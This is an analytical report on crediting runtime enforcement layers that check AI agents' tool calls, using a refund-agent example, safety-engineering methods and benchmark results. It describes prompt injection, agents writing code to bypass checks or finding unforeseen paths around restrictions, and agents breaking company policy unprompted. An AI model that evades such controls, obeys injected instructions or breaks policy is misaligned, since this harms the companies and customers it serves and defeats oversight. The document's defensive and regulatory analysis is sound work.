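# Should Regulators Count External Runtime Enforcement Layers as Safety Controls for AI Agents?

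## What an enforcement layer does between an agent and the systems it acts on

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out actions in other systems, such as sending an email or paying a refund. Companies that use agents increasingly place separate software, called an enforcement layer, between the agent and those systems. While the agent is running, the layer checks each action the agent proposes and allows it, blocks it or escalates it to a person. Regulators and insurers must decide whether using such a layer should change what the law requires of a company, what its insurance costs, or who pays when an agent does harm. The answer depends on how these layers work and where they fail.

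### Agents, tool calls and the companies involved

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, does not define an agent, so *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes agents by what they do. An agent breaks a goal into sub-tasks, calls external tools, carries out intermediate steps without human approval for each one, changes the state of other systems and adjusts its plan to the results. One of the paper's examples is a customer-service agent that looks up orders, answers complaints and pays refunds.

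The language model inside an agent only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request for other software to do something. In a code sample from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, a refund call holds an order number, an amount and a reason ("Defective product"). The program that hosts the model sends the call to a server, which executes it. An enforcement layer adds a check on whether this agent may use this tool with these arguments at this time. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, has no such check built in, as Microsoft pointed out in April 2026.

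Several companies can be involved when an agent issues a refund. One firm trains the language model. Under the EU AI Act, the provider develops the AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority in a professional capacity. A retailer that rents a customer-service agent from a software firm is a deployer, while one that builds an agent and runs it under its own name is both provider and deployer. The Act assigns different duties to each role.

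The enforcement layer may come from yet another company. AWS made its product generally available on 3 March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). A month later Microsoft released a free, open-source layer (Microsoft, *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*, 2026). *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) lists more than a dozen other products that check some part of what agents do. Errico (2026) wrote a vendor-neutral specification, *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, to set the requirements before the market settled on proprietary designs. Much of what is publicly known about these layers comes from the firms that make them, which is a reason to treat their claims with some care.

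### Three refunds

For example, an online retailer might let its complaints agent issue refunds of up to 200 euros alone and refer larger ones to a person. The retailer's rule set, the written conditions the layer uses to make decisions, would also require that the order belong to the customer in the conversation and that each order be refunded at most once.

A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken. The agent finds the order and proposes a refund of 45 euros. The layer intercepts this call before it reaches the payment system. The timing is essential, as Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, explain: software that reads the records afterwards can raise an alarm, but by then the money has gone. (Two of the three work at Kyvvu, a company that makes an enforcement layer.)

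The layer then collects the facts its rules need: the identities of the agent and the customer it is serving, the arguments of the call, and the history of earlier actions. In Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, a design for such checks, the program that hosts the agent passes these facts to the layer as a snapshot, which can include roles, earlier tool calls and approvals. A fact missing from the snapshot cannot affect the decision. The source of the facts also matters. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, warn against decisions that rest on "attributes produced by the very model" under control. The retailer's layer should look up the order's owner in the order database, because an agent deceived by a fraudster would otherwise pass false information to the check.

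Next the layer applies the rule set. The order belongs to the customer, nobody has refunded it before, and 45 is less than 200, so the layer allows the call and the payment system pays the refund.

Ten minutes later the agent loses track of what it has done and proposes the refund again. The agent, customer, order and amount are the same as in the first call, but the history now includes that call, so the layer blocks the payment and returns an error to the agent.

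When another customer asks for a 480-euro refund on a coffee machine, the layer escalates the request. In *Agent tool governance*, part of the documentation for the software development platform GitLab, escalation pauses the agent and brings up a card with the tool's name, a description of the action, and buttons to approve or reject it. After a rejection, the agent may stop or try another route. Surapani and colleagues consider a bare "Allow this action?" inadequate. They want the reviewer to see the exact arguments passed to the tool, the limits of the agent's authority, and the sources that influenced the request, and to be able to approve a narrower action. The clerk reviewing the coffee machine refund could then see whether the 480-euro figure came from the order record or from a sentence in the customer's attachment.

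For each of the three refunds, the layer logs the proposed action, the facts it used and its decision. Microsoft's toolkit links each entry cryptographically to the one before, which makes later tampering detectable. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* states that the log records attempts and decisions but does not verify what happened afterwards in the outside system. The retailer can prove from the log that the layer allowed the 45-euro refund, but it needs its bank records to prove that the customer received the money.

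Products differ in the decisions they can make. Errico's specification adds two, changing the action before it runs and deferring it until more information arrives. Products also differ in where the layer sits. Surapani and colleagues compare six positions, from a guard next to the model to a check inside the service that carries out the action, and find a recurring trade-off. A layer close to the model has access to the task and the conversation, but calls can bypass it more easily. A layer at the payment system catches every refund request that arrives there, but it may receive little more than a valid credential and an amount. They therefore recommend combining positions.

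### Rules, classifiers, people and credentials

The retailer's conditions are fixed rules, so the same facts always produce the same decision. AWS writes such rules in Cedar, a language for access policies. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* states that a matching prohibition overrides any permission and that a request matching no rule is denied. Fixed rules are easy to audit, but they can evaluate only the inputs they are given. For example, a rule that compares 45 with 200 cannot establish whether the lamp was broken.

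Learned classifiers can cover some of what rules cannot express. A classifier is a model that scores material, for example for signs that a customer's message contains hidden instructions to the agent. It can handle free text, but it makes some mistakes and often scores text in isolation, without information about which tool is about to run. Microsoft's specification therefore treats a classifier's score as one piece of evidence for a rule to use. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) divides the work in a similar way. A language model extracts facts from the context, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source, and fixed rules use those facts to make the decision. This makes the decision step predictable, but the extraction step can still go wrong.

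Human approval is best seen as a step the layer triggers. Kaptein and colleagues point out that the main task is deciding when to ask, what to show the reviewer and what an approval allows. If a retailer sent every 10-euro refund to a clerk, the clerk would soon approve everything without checking.

The receiving system itself applies the limits on an agent's credentials. If the agent's key to the payment system permits no refund above 200 euros, a larger refund fails even when the call bypasses the enforcement layer. But companies often issue keys that are far too broad; Errico gives the example of a calendar integration with administrator access to a whole workspace. Credential limits also usually don't take context into account, so a key that permits refunds would let the agent refund the lamp twice.

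The software that developers use to build agents doesn't reliably include any of this. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an audit of three agent frameworks. All three restrict which tools an agent can reach, but none checks the argument values of individual calls by default. With those defaults, the retailer could decide whether its agent has a refund tool but would have to add the 200-euro limit itself.

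### Why an instruction in the prompt is not an enforcement layer

The easiest way to impose the limit is to write it into the prompt, the text that the model receives before it starts work: "Never refund more than 200 euros without approval." Surapani and colleagues accept that training and instructions make models propose forbidden actions less often, which leaves fewer for external checks to catch.

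But the instruction enters the model in the same stream as the customer's messages and any documents the agent opens. An attacker may use those messages or documents to tell the agent to ignore the limit, a technique known as prompt injection. If the model does propose a refund of 900 euros, nothing in the prompt can stop the proposal from reaching the payment system. A prompt also leaves no record that anyone applied the rule. In an internal test by Microsoft, which promotes its own enforcement layer, agents with prompt instructions alone had a policy violation rate of about 27 per cent.

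*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) separates the two mechanisms. Its design places a signed token in the prompt and tells the model that high-risk calls require one, an instruction the model may disregard. The software that executes the calls verifies the token independently. This external check rejected every unauthorised call regardless of what the model attempted, as its design guarantees.

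Checks inside the agent's own program can stop an action, but an agent that can write and run code could in principle write code that avoids them.

### The formal version

Kaptein and colleagues express the idea as a function. Each policy, roughly one rule in the rule set, takes four inputs and returns a number between 0 and 1:

π(A, P, s, Σ) → [0, 1]

A is the agent's identity. P is its path, the sequence of steps it has taken so far on the task. The proposed next action is s, and Σ is the organisational state, which holds relevant facts about all of the company's agents. The output is the probability that carrying out s would violate the policy. The same inputs always give the same probability, so an auditor can recompute it.

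The retailer's rules fit this form. The one-refund rule returns 1 if P contains an earlier refund of the same order. If another agent paid that refund, for instance through the telephone line, only Σ contains it. The approval rule returns 1 if the amount exceeds 200 euros and P contains no approval. Once the clerk approves the refund for the coffee machine, the approval becomes a step in P and the rule returns 0.

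The layer then combines its n policies into one score:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)

Two policies with outputs of 0.1 and 0.2 give a combined score v of 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. Kaptein and colleagues read v as the probability that the action violates at least one policy. This holds only if the violations are statistically independent, which is doubtful for several rules about the same refund. Ten policies at 0.05 each give a v of about 0.40, enough to stop an action that no single policy would have stopped. The company sets the thresholds at which the layer lets an action pass, steers it (for instance by asking for approval) or blocks it. Blocking everything would prevent violations but also all useful work, so the aim is to complete as much useful work as possible while keeping expected violations within a budget.

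Ordinary access control is a special case in which the function depends only on A and the type of action and returns 0 or 1. Prompting is "not a case at all", because a prompt changes which actions the agent is likely to propose but does not evaluate them.

The weak point is calling the output a probability, because an output of 0.7 should then correspond to an actual violation seven times in ten. Checking that requires large collections of agent records in which people have marked the violations. Kaptein and colleagues concede that such data do not yet exist at the necessary scale, and that Kyvvu's own product uses its scores as indicators of severity. *Agentao* (2026) avoids the problem with a function that outputs a decision to allow, prompt a person, or deny. For most rules, including the retailer's, the two versions are equivalent in practice, but an insurer would be wrong to read v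 as an expected frequency of loss.

### How harm can still occur

A company with an enforcement layer can still suffer or cause harm in four ways.

| Type | What happened | In the retailer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked action | The action never reached the layer | The agent runs a script that contacts the payment provider directly |
| Wrong decision | The layer misapplied its rules | Two agents refund one order at the same moment, and the layer relies on an outdated refund record |
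| Wrong rule | The rules permitted something they should not have | No rule limits refunds per customer, and one customer collects thirty refunds of 190 euros |
| Residual harm | Harm followed although the rules were reasonable | The customer lied about the lamp |

Some actions can go unchecked because, as Toyoda and colleagues stress, a control can evaluate only what crosses the point where it sits. Designs tend to assume that this doesn't happen. Zhang and colleagues state as a premise of ActGov that no action takes effect without passing their check, and Kaptein and colleagues call the equivalent premise in their framework an assumption about architecture that they have not proved.

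The problem of the outdated refund record can also occur in a real product, Kyvvu's layer, which updates the state that agents share after a short delay. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that the layer may miss violations when many agents act at once. Errors by a classifier or a fact-extracting model also lead to wrong decisions.

If a rule is wrong, the layer still enforces it as written. Microsoft gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read a database and post in a chat service, so it could publish the customer list without breaking either rule. Microsoft's toolkit allows every action if a developer forgets to load the rules, and the dashboard may still show the agent as "governed". Developers also make smaller mistakes when they turn a policy into code. The example in AWS's documentation is supposed to permit refunds of $500 or less, but the code permits only refunds under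 $500. That mistake blocks a legitimate refund, but the opposite mistake would let the agent pay refunds that the policy forbids.

Some harm remains because an enforcement layer controls actions but has limited ability to check whether the reasons for them are true. Microsoft says its toolkit does not detect invented content in a call that the rules allow. A retailer might tolerate an occasional false claim for a 45-euro lamp because the checks that would prevent it cost more than the lamp.

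An allowed action is one that the layer checked and permitted, so unchecked actions are excluded. Wrong decisions, wrong rules and residual harm can all involve allowed actions, so a log entry marked "allowed" doesn't show which of them occurred. With fixed rules, an investigator can run the logged facts through the same version of the rule set. A different result suggests a wrong decision. If the result is the same, the decision may still have been wrong because the logged facts were wrong, as with an outdated refund record, so the investigator also has to compare those facts with the retailer's own accounts. If the facts were right, distinguishing a wrong rule from residual harm requires a judgment about which rules a careful retailer would have written, which can't be made from the log alone.

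## What it means to count a control

Credit is any legal or financial advantage a company gets for having a control in place. People who disagree about whether enforcement layers deserve credit often have different advantages in mind. To say how much protection a layer must provide to earn credit, we first need to distinguish five of these advantages.

### Five kinds of credit

The cases in this table are hypothetical. Each supposes a law or contract that the retailer with the refund agent might face.

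| Credit | What the company gains | In the retailer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption | Its system drops out of a regulated category | A law covers agents that pay out money unsupervised. The retailer argues that its agent falls outside the law because a person approves refunds above 200 euros |
| Evidence | The control helps to show that the company has met a duty | A law demands reasonable precautions against wrongful payments, and the retailer produces its rule set and logs |
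| Substitution | The control replaces another required safeguard | A law requires a clerk to check every refund above 50 euros. The retailer asks to let the layer check those up to 200 |
| Price | An insurer lowers the premium, or a financial regulator lowers the capital that a firm must hold against losses | The insurer takes 10 per cent off the policy that covers wrongful refunds |
| Liability relief | The company owes less after harm occurs | A fraudster diverts another customer's refund to his own card. The retailer owes that customer less because the layer had checked the payment |

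A regulator can consistently favour some of these and reject others. It could accept the retailer's logs as evidence and still refuse the exemption. Accepting them as evidence leaves the duty in force, so an inspector can read the logs and find them inadequate. An exempt agent would be free of every duty in the law, including those unrelated to the size of a refund, such as handling complaints fairly.

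Counting the layer as a substitute for another safeguard carries a risk that counting it as evidence does not, because the other safeguard is removed. Suppose the layer stops most wrongful refunds and the clerk would have caught some of the rest. Removing the clerk then increases losses, even though the layer works as its vendor promised.

Premium discounts and liability relief differ mainly in who pays if the credit is too generous. An insurer that overrates the layer loses its own money and can raise the premium at the next renewal, whereas a court or legislature that overrates it leaves the loss with the defrauded customer, who never agreed to rely on the layer and had no way to inspect it. It is therefore coherent to let insurers experiment with discounts while opposing any reduction in liability. The opposite position is also coherent, since an insurer without loss records may refuse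 a discount while a court treats the same layer as a sign that the retailer took care.

### How engineers put a number on a safeguard

Chemical plants and fuel depots have had to decide for decades how much to rely on each of their safeguards. Many use layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which several companies developed internally before a textbook appeared in 2001. In the conference paper *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), two of whom were among the textbook's principal authors, estimate that engineers have probably performed several million of these analyses, and complain that many break the rules.

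In LOPA, engineers count a plant's existing safeguards to work out how much protection a further safety system must add. EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, explains that the fewer safeguards there are, the more protection that system must provide. If engineers count a safeguard that doesn't deserve credit, they will therefore make the new system too weak.

The basic quantity is the probability of failure on demand. A demand is an occasion on which a safeguard has to act, and this is the probability that it fails to do so. The risk reduction factor is the inverse:

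risk reduction factor = 1 / probability of failure on demand

A relief valve that fails to open on one demand in 100 has a probability of failure of 0.01 and a risk reduction factor of 100. To estimate how often an accident will happen, engineers multiply the yearly frequency of its cause by the failure probability of each safeguard.

*BS IEC 61511-3:2003* (British Standards Institution, 2003), the first edition of the guidance to the international standard for automatic safety systems in the process industries, contains a worked example. A reactor loses its cooling water about once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year. Pressure rises and could rupture a column and start a fire. The control system should shut off the steam, an operator should respond to an alarm, and a relief valve should open. Their probabilities of failure are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.01. The analysts add two more factors of 0.1, because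 ignition sources are rare and few people may enter the area. Multiplying all six numbers gives 0.0000001 a year, or one such event in ten million years.

The analysts then consider another cause, a failure of the steam control loop. Its frequency is also 0.1 a year, but the control system cannot protect the plant against its own failure, so they remove its factor from the calculation. The estimate rises to one event in a million years, ten times the earlier frequency, although the equipment has not changed.

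### Tests for a protection layer

Before engineers may count a safeguard as an independent protection layer, the same guidance requires it to be specific, independent, dependable and auditable. (The 2003 text also reserves that name for safeguards that reduce the risk at least a hundredfold, though weaker ones, like the alarm in the example, still enter the multiplication.)

A specific safeguard exists to prevent one hazardous event. An enforcement layer that checks refunds, emails and database queries would not be specific as a whole, but a single rule within it, such as one refund per order, could be. The process-safety firm Primatech notes that a safeguard may qualify in one accident scenario and not in another. Regulators should likewise decide how much credit to give an enforcement layer for each scenario. They could give the retailer's layer some credit against duplicate refunds but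 none against customers who lie about a broken lamp.

An enforcement layer is independent to the degree that its failures are unrelated to those of the agent it checks. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), British guidance that followed the explosions at the Buncefield fuel depot, counts two safeguards as one if they share a sensor, a valve or a human operator, at least in the simplest form of analysis it allows. If the retailer's layer gets the owner of an order from the agent, the agent is a shared sensor. Looking up the owner in the order database removes that particular dependence.

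Dependability covers everything that could stop the safeguard from working, including ways around it. Bridges and Dowell give the example of a relief valve. Several companies found failure probabilities of 0.001 to 0.02 for the valve itself. But maintenance staff sometimes close a second valve on the same pipe and forget to reopen it, and the probability of that was 0.01 to 0.04, even where a tag marked the valve as one to keep open. A later textbook therefore uses a failure probability of 0.1 for the whole arrangement until a site proves through independent audits that it does better, or installs something more reliable than a tag. For an enforcement layer, the corresponding failures are a script that contacts the payment provider directly and a deployment in which someone forgot to load the rules. A vendor's miss rate doesn't cover the script, because it measures only the share of harmful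 actions reaching the layer that the layer permits.

A safeguard is auditable if the company can keep testing it. Bridges and colleagues describe the main abuse of LOPA as taking failure probabilities from a published list without checking that the plant's own equipment achieves them or maintaining it so that it does. A safeguard without adequate maintenance gets no credit. The fuel-storage guidance also warns that manufacturers' data may come from an idealised environment, and a miss rate that a vendor measured on its own test cases deserves the same suspicion.

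### Why an ordinary control system gets little credit

A plant's ordinary control system keeps temperatures, flows and tank levels in their normal range. It often prevents accidents too, but engineers may claim only a small risk reduction for it. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2003), which reproduces the first edition of IEC 61511, limits the claimed reduction to a factor below 10. The 2016 edition also allows a factor of exactly 10, according to Ed Marszal, a long-standing member of the American standards committee, in a podcast by his consultancy Kenexis. To claim more, a company must design the control system to the safety standard.

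The ceiling is deliberately cautious. A table from the original LOPA textbook, put online by AIChE, the American chemical engineers' institute, gives failure probabilities between 0.1 and 0.01 from literature and industry but uses 0.1. According to the fuel-storage guidance, good past performance is not enough because staff may make minor changes to a control system's software without the change control and re-evaluation that a safety system would get. Analysts therefore may not assume a dangerous failure rate below one per 100,000 hours, roughly one in eleven years, even if the plant's records suggest a lower rate.

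The other reason is that the control system may cause the problem it is supposed to stop, as the steam loop did. Under the 2016 edition, engineers may credit one protective function of the control system if that system caused the problem, and two if something else did. Marszal's calculations support the limit of two. Two functions that share only the central processor can together reduce risk by a factor of 100, but adding a third cannot raise that to 1,000, because the processor will sometimes fail and disable all of them. He also warns that backup controllers, which take over when the main one fails, share its firmware and diagnostics, and that an undetected failure never triggers the switch.

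In the retailer's case, the agent is the control system, because it does the everyday work and causes most of the demands. The instructions in its prompt and any checks inside its own program are part of it, so they should not count separately as protection when the agent goes wrong. An external enforcement layer has a better claim to credit, but if the retailer rewrites its refund rules before every sale without retesting them, the layer has the same weakness that justifies limiting control systems to a factor of 10, and the same limit would be sensible for the layer. A second copy of the layer would help if the first crashed, but it would repeat the first copy's wrong decisions.

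### One hundred harmful refunds

Suppose that without an enforcement layer the agent would pay 100 harmful refunds a year. The retailer installs a layer with a miss rate of 5 per cent, and all 100 reach it. Five get through, so the risk reduction factor is 20.

Strictly speaking, this uses the engineers' arithmetic but not their categories. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, applies probability of failure on demand to systems that must act no more than once a year, and failures per hour to those that must act more often. The failures also differ, because a valve may stick at random, whereas a missing rule is a systematic failure that lets through every refund of a certain type. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, engineers can assess many systematic failures only qualitatively.

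Now suppose that 20 of the 100 come from a mistake that the rule set shares. The retailer does not refund clearance items, but an outdated policy document lists them as refundable, and the same employee used it to write both the agent's instructions and the rules. All 20 clearance refunds pass. The layer also misses 5 per cent of the other 80, or 4, so 24 harmful refunds get through. The reduction is now about fourfold instead of twentyfold.

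If s is the share of harmful refunds that the layer cannot catch because of a common mistake, and m is its miss rate for the rest, then

risk reduction factor = 1 / (s + (1 − s) × m)

| Case | Harmful refunds left | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| No shared mistake, 5 per cent miss rate | 5 | 20 |
| 20 shared, 5 per cent miss rate for the rest | 24 | 4.2 |
| 20 shared, the layer catches all the rest | 20 | 5 |
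| 10 shared, 5 per cent miss rate for the rest | 14.5 | 6.9 |
| 20 shared, two layers with 5 per cent miss rates for the rest | 20.2 | 5 |

A perfect layer would barely improve on the second row, while halving the shared mistakes would help much more. Someone who simply multiplied the two layers in the last row would claim a factor of 400. Refunds that bypass the layer have the same effect in the formula as shared mistakes, so the fourth row also describes a layer that 10 of the 100 refunds never reach.

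The layer's effect can be even smaller when measured in money. If the clearance refunds average 190 euros and the others 45, the layer reduces the total loss from 7,400 euros to 3,980, a cut of less than half. An insurer should care more about the amount lost than about the number of refunds.

Testing may not reveal any of this. If the testers label their cases using the outdated policy, they will mark the clearance refunds as correct, and the test will still produce the 5 per cent figure. Buncefield is a real case in which analysts and designers shared a mistaken belief. According to Bridges and colleagues, few analysts before the accident would have expected spilled petrol to explode on that scale, so they would have thought protections that now seem necessary were excessive. The 20 in the refund case is invented. A retailer could estimate its own figure by asking someone who did not help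 write the rules to review a sample of the refunds the layer allowed.

### Attackers and agents that adapt

The analogy with process safety has a serious weakness. Multiplying failure probabilities makes sense when the demands on a safeguard arise without regard to its gaps, as when petrol escapes through a valve left open, but a fraudster looks for the gaps. If he tries 20 versions of a false claim, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. With fixed rules, he can then reuse the successful version on new orders until the retailer notices. A miss rate measured on an agent's ordinary errors is therefore a very poor guide to how often he will succeed.

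Agents can cause a similar problem without any attacker. Kaptein and colleagues warn that restrictions may push an agent onto paths nobody anticipated. An agent that can write code may even create such a path itself. An agent that is good at finding ways to finish a task will also be good at finding these paths.

Process engineers have partial answers. Marszal's list of current criteria includes security against tampering, which for an enforcement layer would mean at least that the agent cannot edit the rules. Bridges and colleagues also say that engineers must not use LOPA where safeguards aren't independent, and must instead use methods that model the dependence. Plenty of harm is also accidental. An agent that forgets it has already refunded a lamp isn't looking for gaps in the rules, so a risk reduction factor for duplicate refunds can be meaningful even if one for fraud is not.

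A stronger reply is that some limits do not depend on what the agent is trying to do. Kaptein and colleagues regard access control as genuine enforcement, since an agent without permission to send email cannot send it, however it reasons. Limits on a payment key work the same way. If the key allows refunds of up to 200 euros and no more than 20 a day, the agent can lose at most 4,000 euros a day through it. Unlike a miss rate, this limit caps the loss however persistent a fraudster is, but it doesn't predict how often losses occur.

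But the cap leaves a lot uncovered. It allows twenty false refunds a day, and it doesn't prevent harm that comes from combining permitted steps. In one of Kaptein and colleagues' examples, a bank separates an advisory agent, which may see confidential deals, from a trading agent. The advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then delegates a task to the trading agent, and information crosses the barrier even though each agent stayed within its permissions. The cap also applies to only one key. An agent that finds a broader key in a file, or gets a hurried clerk to approve a larger payment, is no longer subject to it.

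## How well enforcement layers work

The 5 per cent miss rate in the refund example is invented. Researchers have begun to measure real miss rates, mostly on benchmarks, which are sets of simulated tasks. In these tasks, an agent works for a mock bank, airline or shop, and a program scores the result. A useful test reports both how many harmful actions got through and how much legitimate work the agent still finished.

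### Attacks hidden in what the agent reads

Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov, their combination of fixed rules and a fact-extracting model, against prompt injection. One of their two benchmarks, AgentDojo, has 629 cases. Each gives the agent an ordinary task, such as handling email or paying a bill, and hides an attacker's instruction in something the agent will read. The researchers used half the cases to develop the rules, which GPT-5.5 drafted over ten rounds and people reviewed. They then tested ActGov on the other half, with four different models as the agent.

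Without a defence, 3 to 7 per cent of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model, while none succeeded with ActGov. But the agent based on DeepSeek-v4-pro completed fewer of the tasks that involved no attack, 76 per cent instead of 88. AgentDyn is a benchmark in which agents must often take the target of an action from what they read. With ActGov, at most 0.7 per cent of attacks on that benchmark succeeded, and the same agent completed 60 per cent of its tasks instead of 77.

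An attack success rate can understate a layer's miss rate, the share of harmful actions it fails to stop, because the total includes attacks that the agent ignored without any help. In the DeepSeek test on AgentDojo, about 19 of some 314 attacks succeeded without a layer. If no other harmful actions reached ActGov, its perfect score is weak evidence, because a layer with a true miss rate of 15 per cent would stop all 19 about one time in 20.

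An agent that falls for more attacks gives the layer a harder test. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) tested NOMOS, a program that turns a company's written policy into fixed rules, using a small open model on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Without the rules, attackers reached their goal in 46.5 per cent of 288 runs, or about 134. With the rules in place, no payment reached an attacker's account, so a miss rate above roughly 2 per cent is unlikely for attacks of this kind. Task completion without attacks fell from 79 to 71 per cent, although with only 16 tasks that drop could be due to chance.

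Yu and colleagues also ran Progent, an earlier layer in which a language model writes new rules for each request. Attackers succeeded in 5.6 per cent of those runs, mostly when the user had asked the agent to pay a bill "like last month". That request did not specify an account, so rules based on it could not exclude the attacker's account. NOMOS instead applied a rule from the bank's policy, which allows payments only to recipients whom the user has named or who appear in the transaction history. The rule stopped the attacker, but it also blocked a legitimate payment in another task because the correct account number appeared only in the bill.

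### Agents that break the policy unprompted

An agent can also break its company's rules when no one is attacking it. In τ²-bench, another benchmark, an agent serves simulated customers under a written policy. The airline policy, for example, forbids changes to the cheapest tickets. Yu and colleagues found that 66.3 per cent of the airline agent's changes to records broke the policy. With NOMOS the share was 2.6 per cent, and the agent also completed its tasks more consistently. In the retail tasks the share fell from 30.8 to 6.9 per cent, a factor of about 4.5, which is less than the factor of 10 that process engineers allow for an ordinary control system.

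These reductions depend on what counts as a violation. The airline's policy requires the customer to confirm changes, and NOMOS reduces violations 14-fold instead of 26-fold if that clause is read more leniently. The reductions also depend on what the other software already prevents. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that hand-written checks added little in a retail test where the tools enforced their own conditions. If the retailer's payment system already rejects a second refund of the same order, an enforcement layer with the same rule deserves little extra credit.

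*Think Before You Act* (2026) measures the contributions of program code and a model separately. Its gate, JevAct, uses code to check facts in the records, such as dates and amounts, and a small model to answer yes-or-no questions about the conversation. On 50 airline tasks, an agent based on GPT-4.1 had a success rate of 50 per cent without the gate, 57 per cent with the model's questions alone, 68 per cent with the code alone and 72 per cent with both. Each figure comes from a single run, and the last two differ by only two tasks.

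That experiment measured completed tasks, not prevented harm. JevAct is also not an enforcement layer in the strict sense, because after two objections it lets the agent's next attempt through unchecked. A regulator who gave credit for "verification before execution" without asking about this would be counting a system that can prompt the agent to reconsider but can't ultimately stop it.

### Fixed rules against model judges

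*VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) compared fixed rules with a model judge on the same 150 scenarios, which were written for the paper. The scenarios covered public administration, corporate IT and data, with references to EU and Austrian law. Two people independently judged whether to allow each proposed action, deny it or refer it to a person, and they agreed on all 150.

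| | VeriWeave's fixed rules | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed, out of 70 actions to deny or refer | 0 | 0 |
| Referred to a person, out of 80 actions to allow | 30 | 1 |
| Referred to a person, out of 50 actions to deny | 0 | 3 |

VeriWeave's rules delayed 37.5 per cent of the legitimate actions. (The paper reports 20 per cent because it divides by all 150 cases.) Policies written for two standard rule engines, one of them Cedar, gave the same result. The model judge was slower, taking 1.3 seconds per decision against less than 9 milliseconds for Cedar. With only 70 harmful cases, zero harmful approvals is still compatible with a miss rate of about 4 per cent. The researchers also report zero harmful approvals in a test of 60,000 synthetic cases, but the correct answers in that test came from the same logic that the rules implement. It can therefore confirm that the software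 applies the rules as designed, but not that the rules themselves are right.

Other comparisons give quite different results. In *StepShield* (2026), a model judge caught 95.4 per cent of the harmful behaviour and raised false alarms on 5.6 per cent of the rest, while a static detector caught 86 per cent and raised false alarms on 78 per cent. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) tested judges for a personnel application and a security application at a company, using 100 inputs and 100 outputs for each. The best judge, GPT-4o, was right 68 to 73 per cent of the time. That model is now old, and the miss rate cannot be calculated from accuracy alone, because accuracy counts missed harm and false blocks together.

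Part of the disagreement arises because "fixed rules" can mean two different kinds of check. VeriWeave's rules test structured facts, such as whether an approved change ticket exists. StepShield's static detector searches for suspicious patterns, which is a much cruder method. Pattern rules also become outdated. *Owner-Harm* (2026) describes rules that were nearly perfect on the kind of cases used to write them but failed on tools with unfamiliar names.

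In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested whether pattern rules and model judges make the same mistakes, using 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which should be blocked. The rules missed 13.4 per cent of those 560 and one judge missed 10.5 per cent, but both missed only 1.3 per cent, close to the 1.4 per cent expected if their errors were independent. Two judges that each missed 10.5 per cent both missed 5.2 per cent, almost five times the rate expected from independent errors. A company that already has a judge would therefore gain more from adding rules than a second judge. On an unfamiliar set of cases, however, the rules missed 52.9 per cent, and their errors overlapped more with the judges' errors.

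The layers sometimes escalated a harmful action instead of blocking it, and one judge did so 47 times. Many of Yang's results depended on whether an escalation counted as a catch or a miss, and changing this reversed five conclusions. For a regulator, the right choice depends on whether a competent person is available to receive the escalation, which testing the software alone can't show.

### The cost of false alarms

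Because harmful actions are usually rare, a false alarm rate of 5.6 per cent can mean that most alarms are false. Suppose the retailer's agent proposes 10,000 refunds a month, of which 10 are harmful. At StepShield's rates, the judge would catch nine or ten of them and stop about 560 legitimate refunds, so fewer than one alarm in fifty would be justified. In StepShield's test set, where 8.1 per cent of the cases were harmful, 60 per cent of the judge's alarms were justified. Benchmarks with a higher share of attacks than real use therefore understate the proportion of alarms that will be false.

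Combining controls can reduce misses but increase false blocks. *AgentTrust* (2026) describes a system in which a model judge reviews the actions that the rules do not block. On 630 test actions, the judge reduced misses from 6.4 to 0.3 per cent but raised false blocks from 2.1 to 4.8 per cent. Judges also take time. When Yu and colleagues rebuilt a published layer that consults a model before every change to a record, airline simulations took 74 per cent longer, whereas fixed rules needed microseconds.

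Zhang and colleagues report the most extreme result, from applying the rules they had developed on AgentDojo to AgentDyn. No attack succeeded, which is slightly better than with the rules made for AgentDyn, but the agent completed only 10 per cent of its tasks, compared with 77 per cent without a layer. Someone who saw only the attack figure would conclude that the rules had transferred well. In a real company, staff would probably switch off such a layer within days and lose its protection.

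### Has anyone measured wrong rules?

Several studies have tested whether enforcement rules are correct, at least against a written policy. Yu and colleagues had a language model draft rules from the policies in τ²-bench and found that 37 per cent of the airline drafts and 13 per cent of the retail drafts could not work as written. One draft required the agent to authenticate the customer before any action, which blocked the lookups needed for authentication. Another required the customer's confirmation before the agent could check a flight's status. Automatic checks caught these defects. Another rule, from a separate set of tasks used in development, passed the automatic checks but blocked 95.9 per cent of the calls in runs where the agent had acted correctly. The researchers found this problem by replaying recorded conversations through the rules, a cheap test that any company with logs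 could run.

Those defects mostly block legitimate work, so somebody will complain. Missing rules are more dangerous because nobody notices them until harm occurs. Kholkar and Ahuja asked models to extract security rules from a company's design documents and compared the output with the rules its engineers had written. The best model, OpenAI's o1, found 53 per cent of the engineers' rules for the personnel application and 19 per cent for the security one. Newer models may do better. In *Think Before You Act*, 42 of 101 incorrect calls passed all of JevAct's questions, because the questions covered the airline's policy but not the customer's request.

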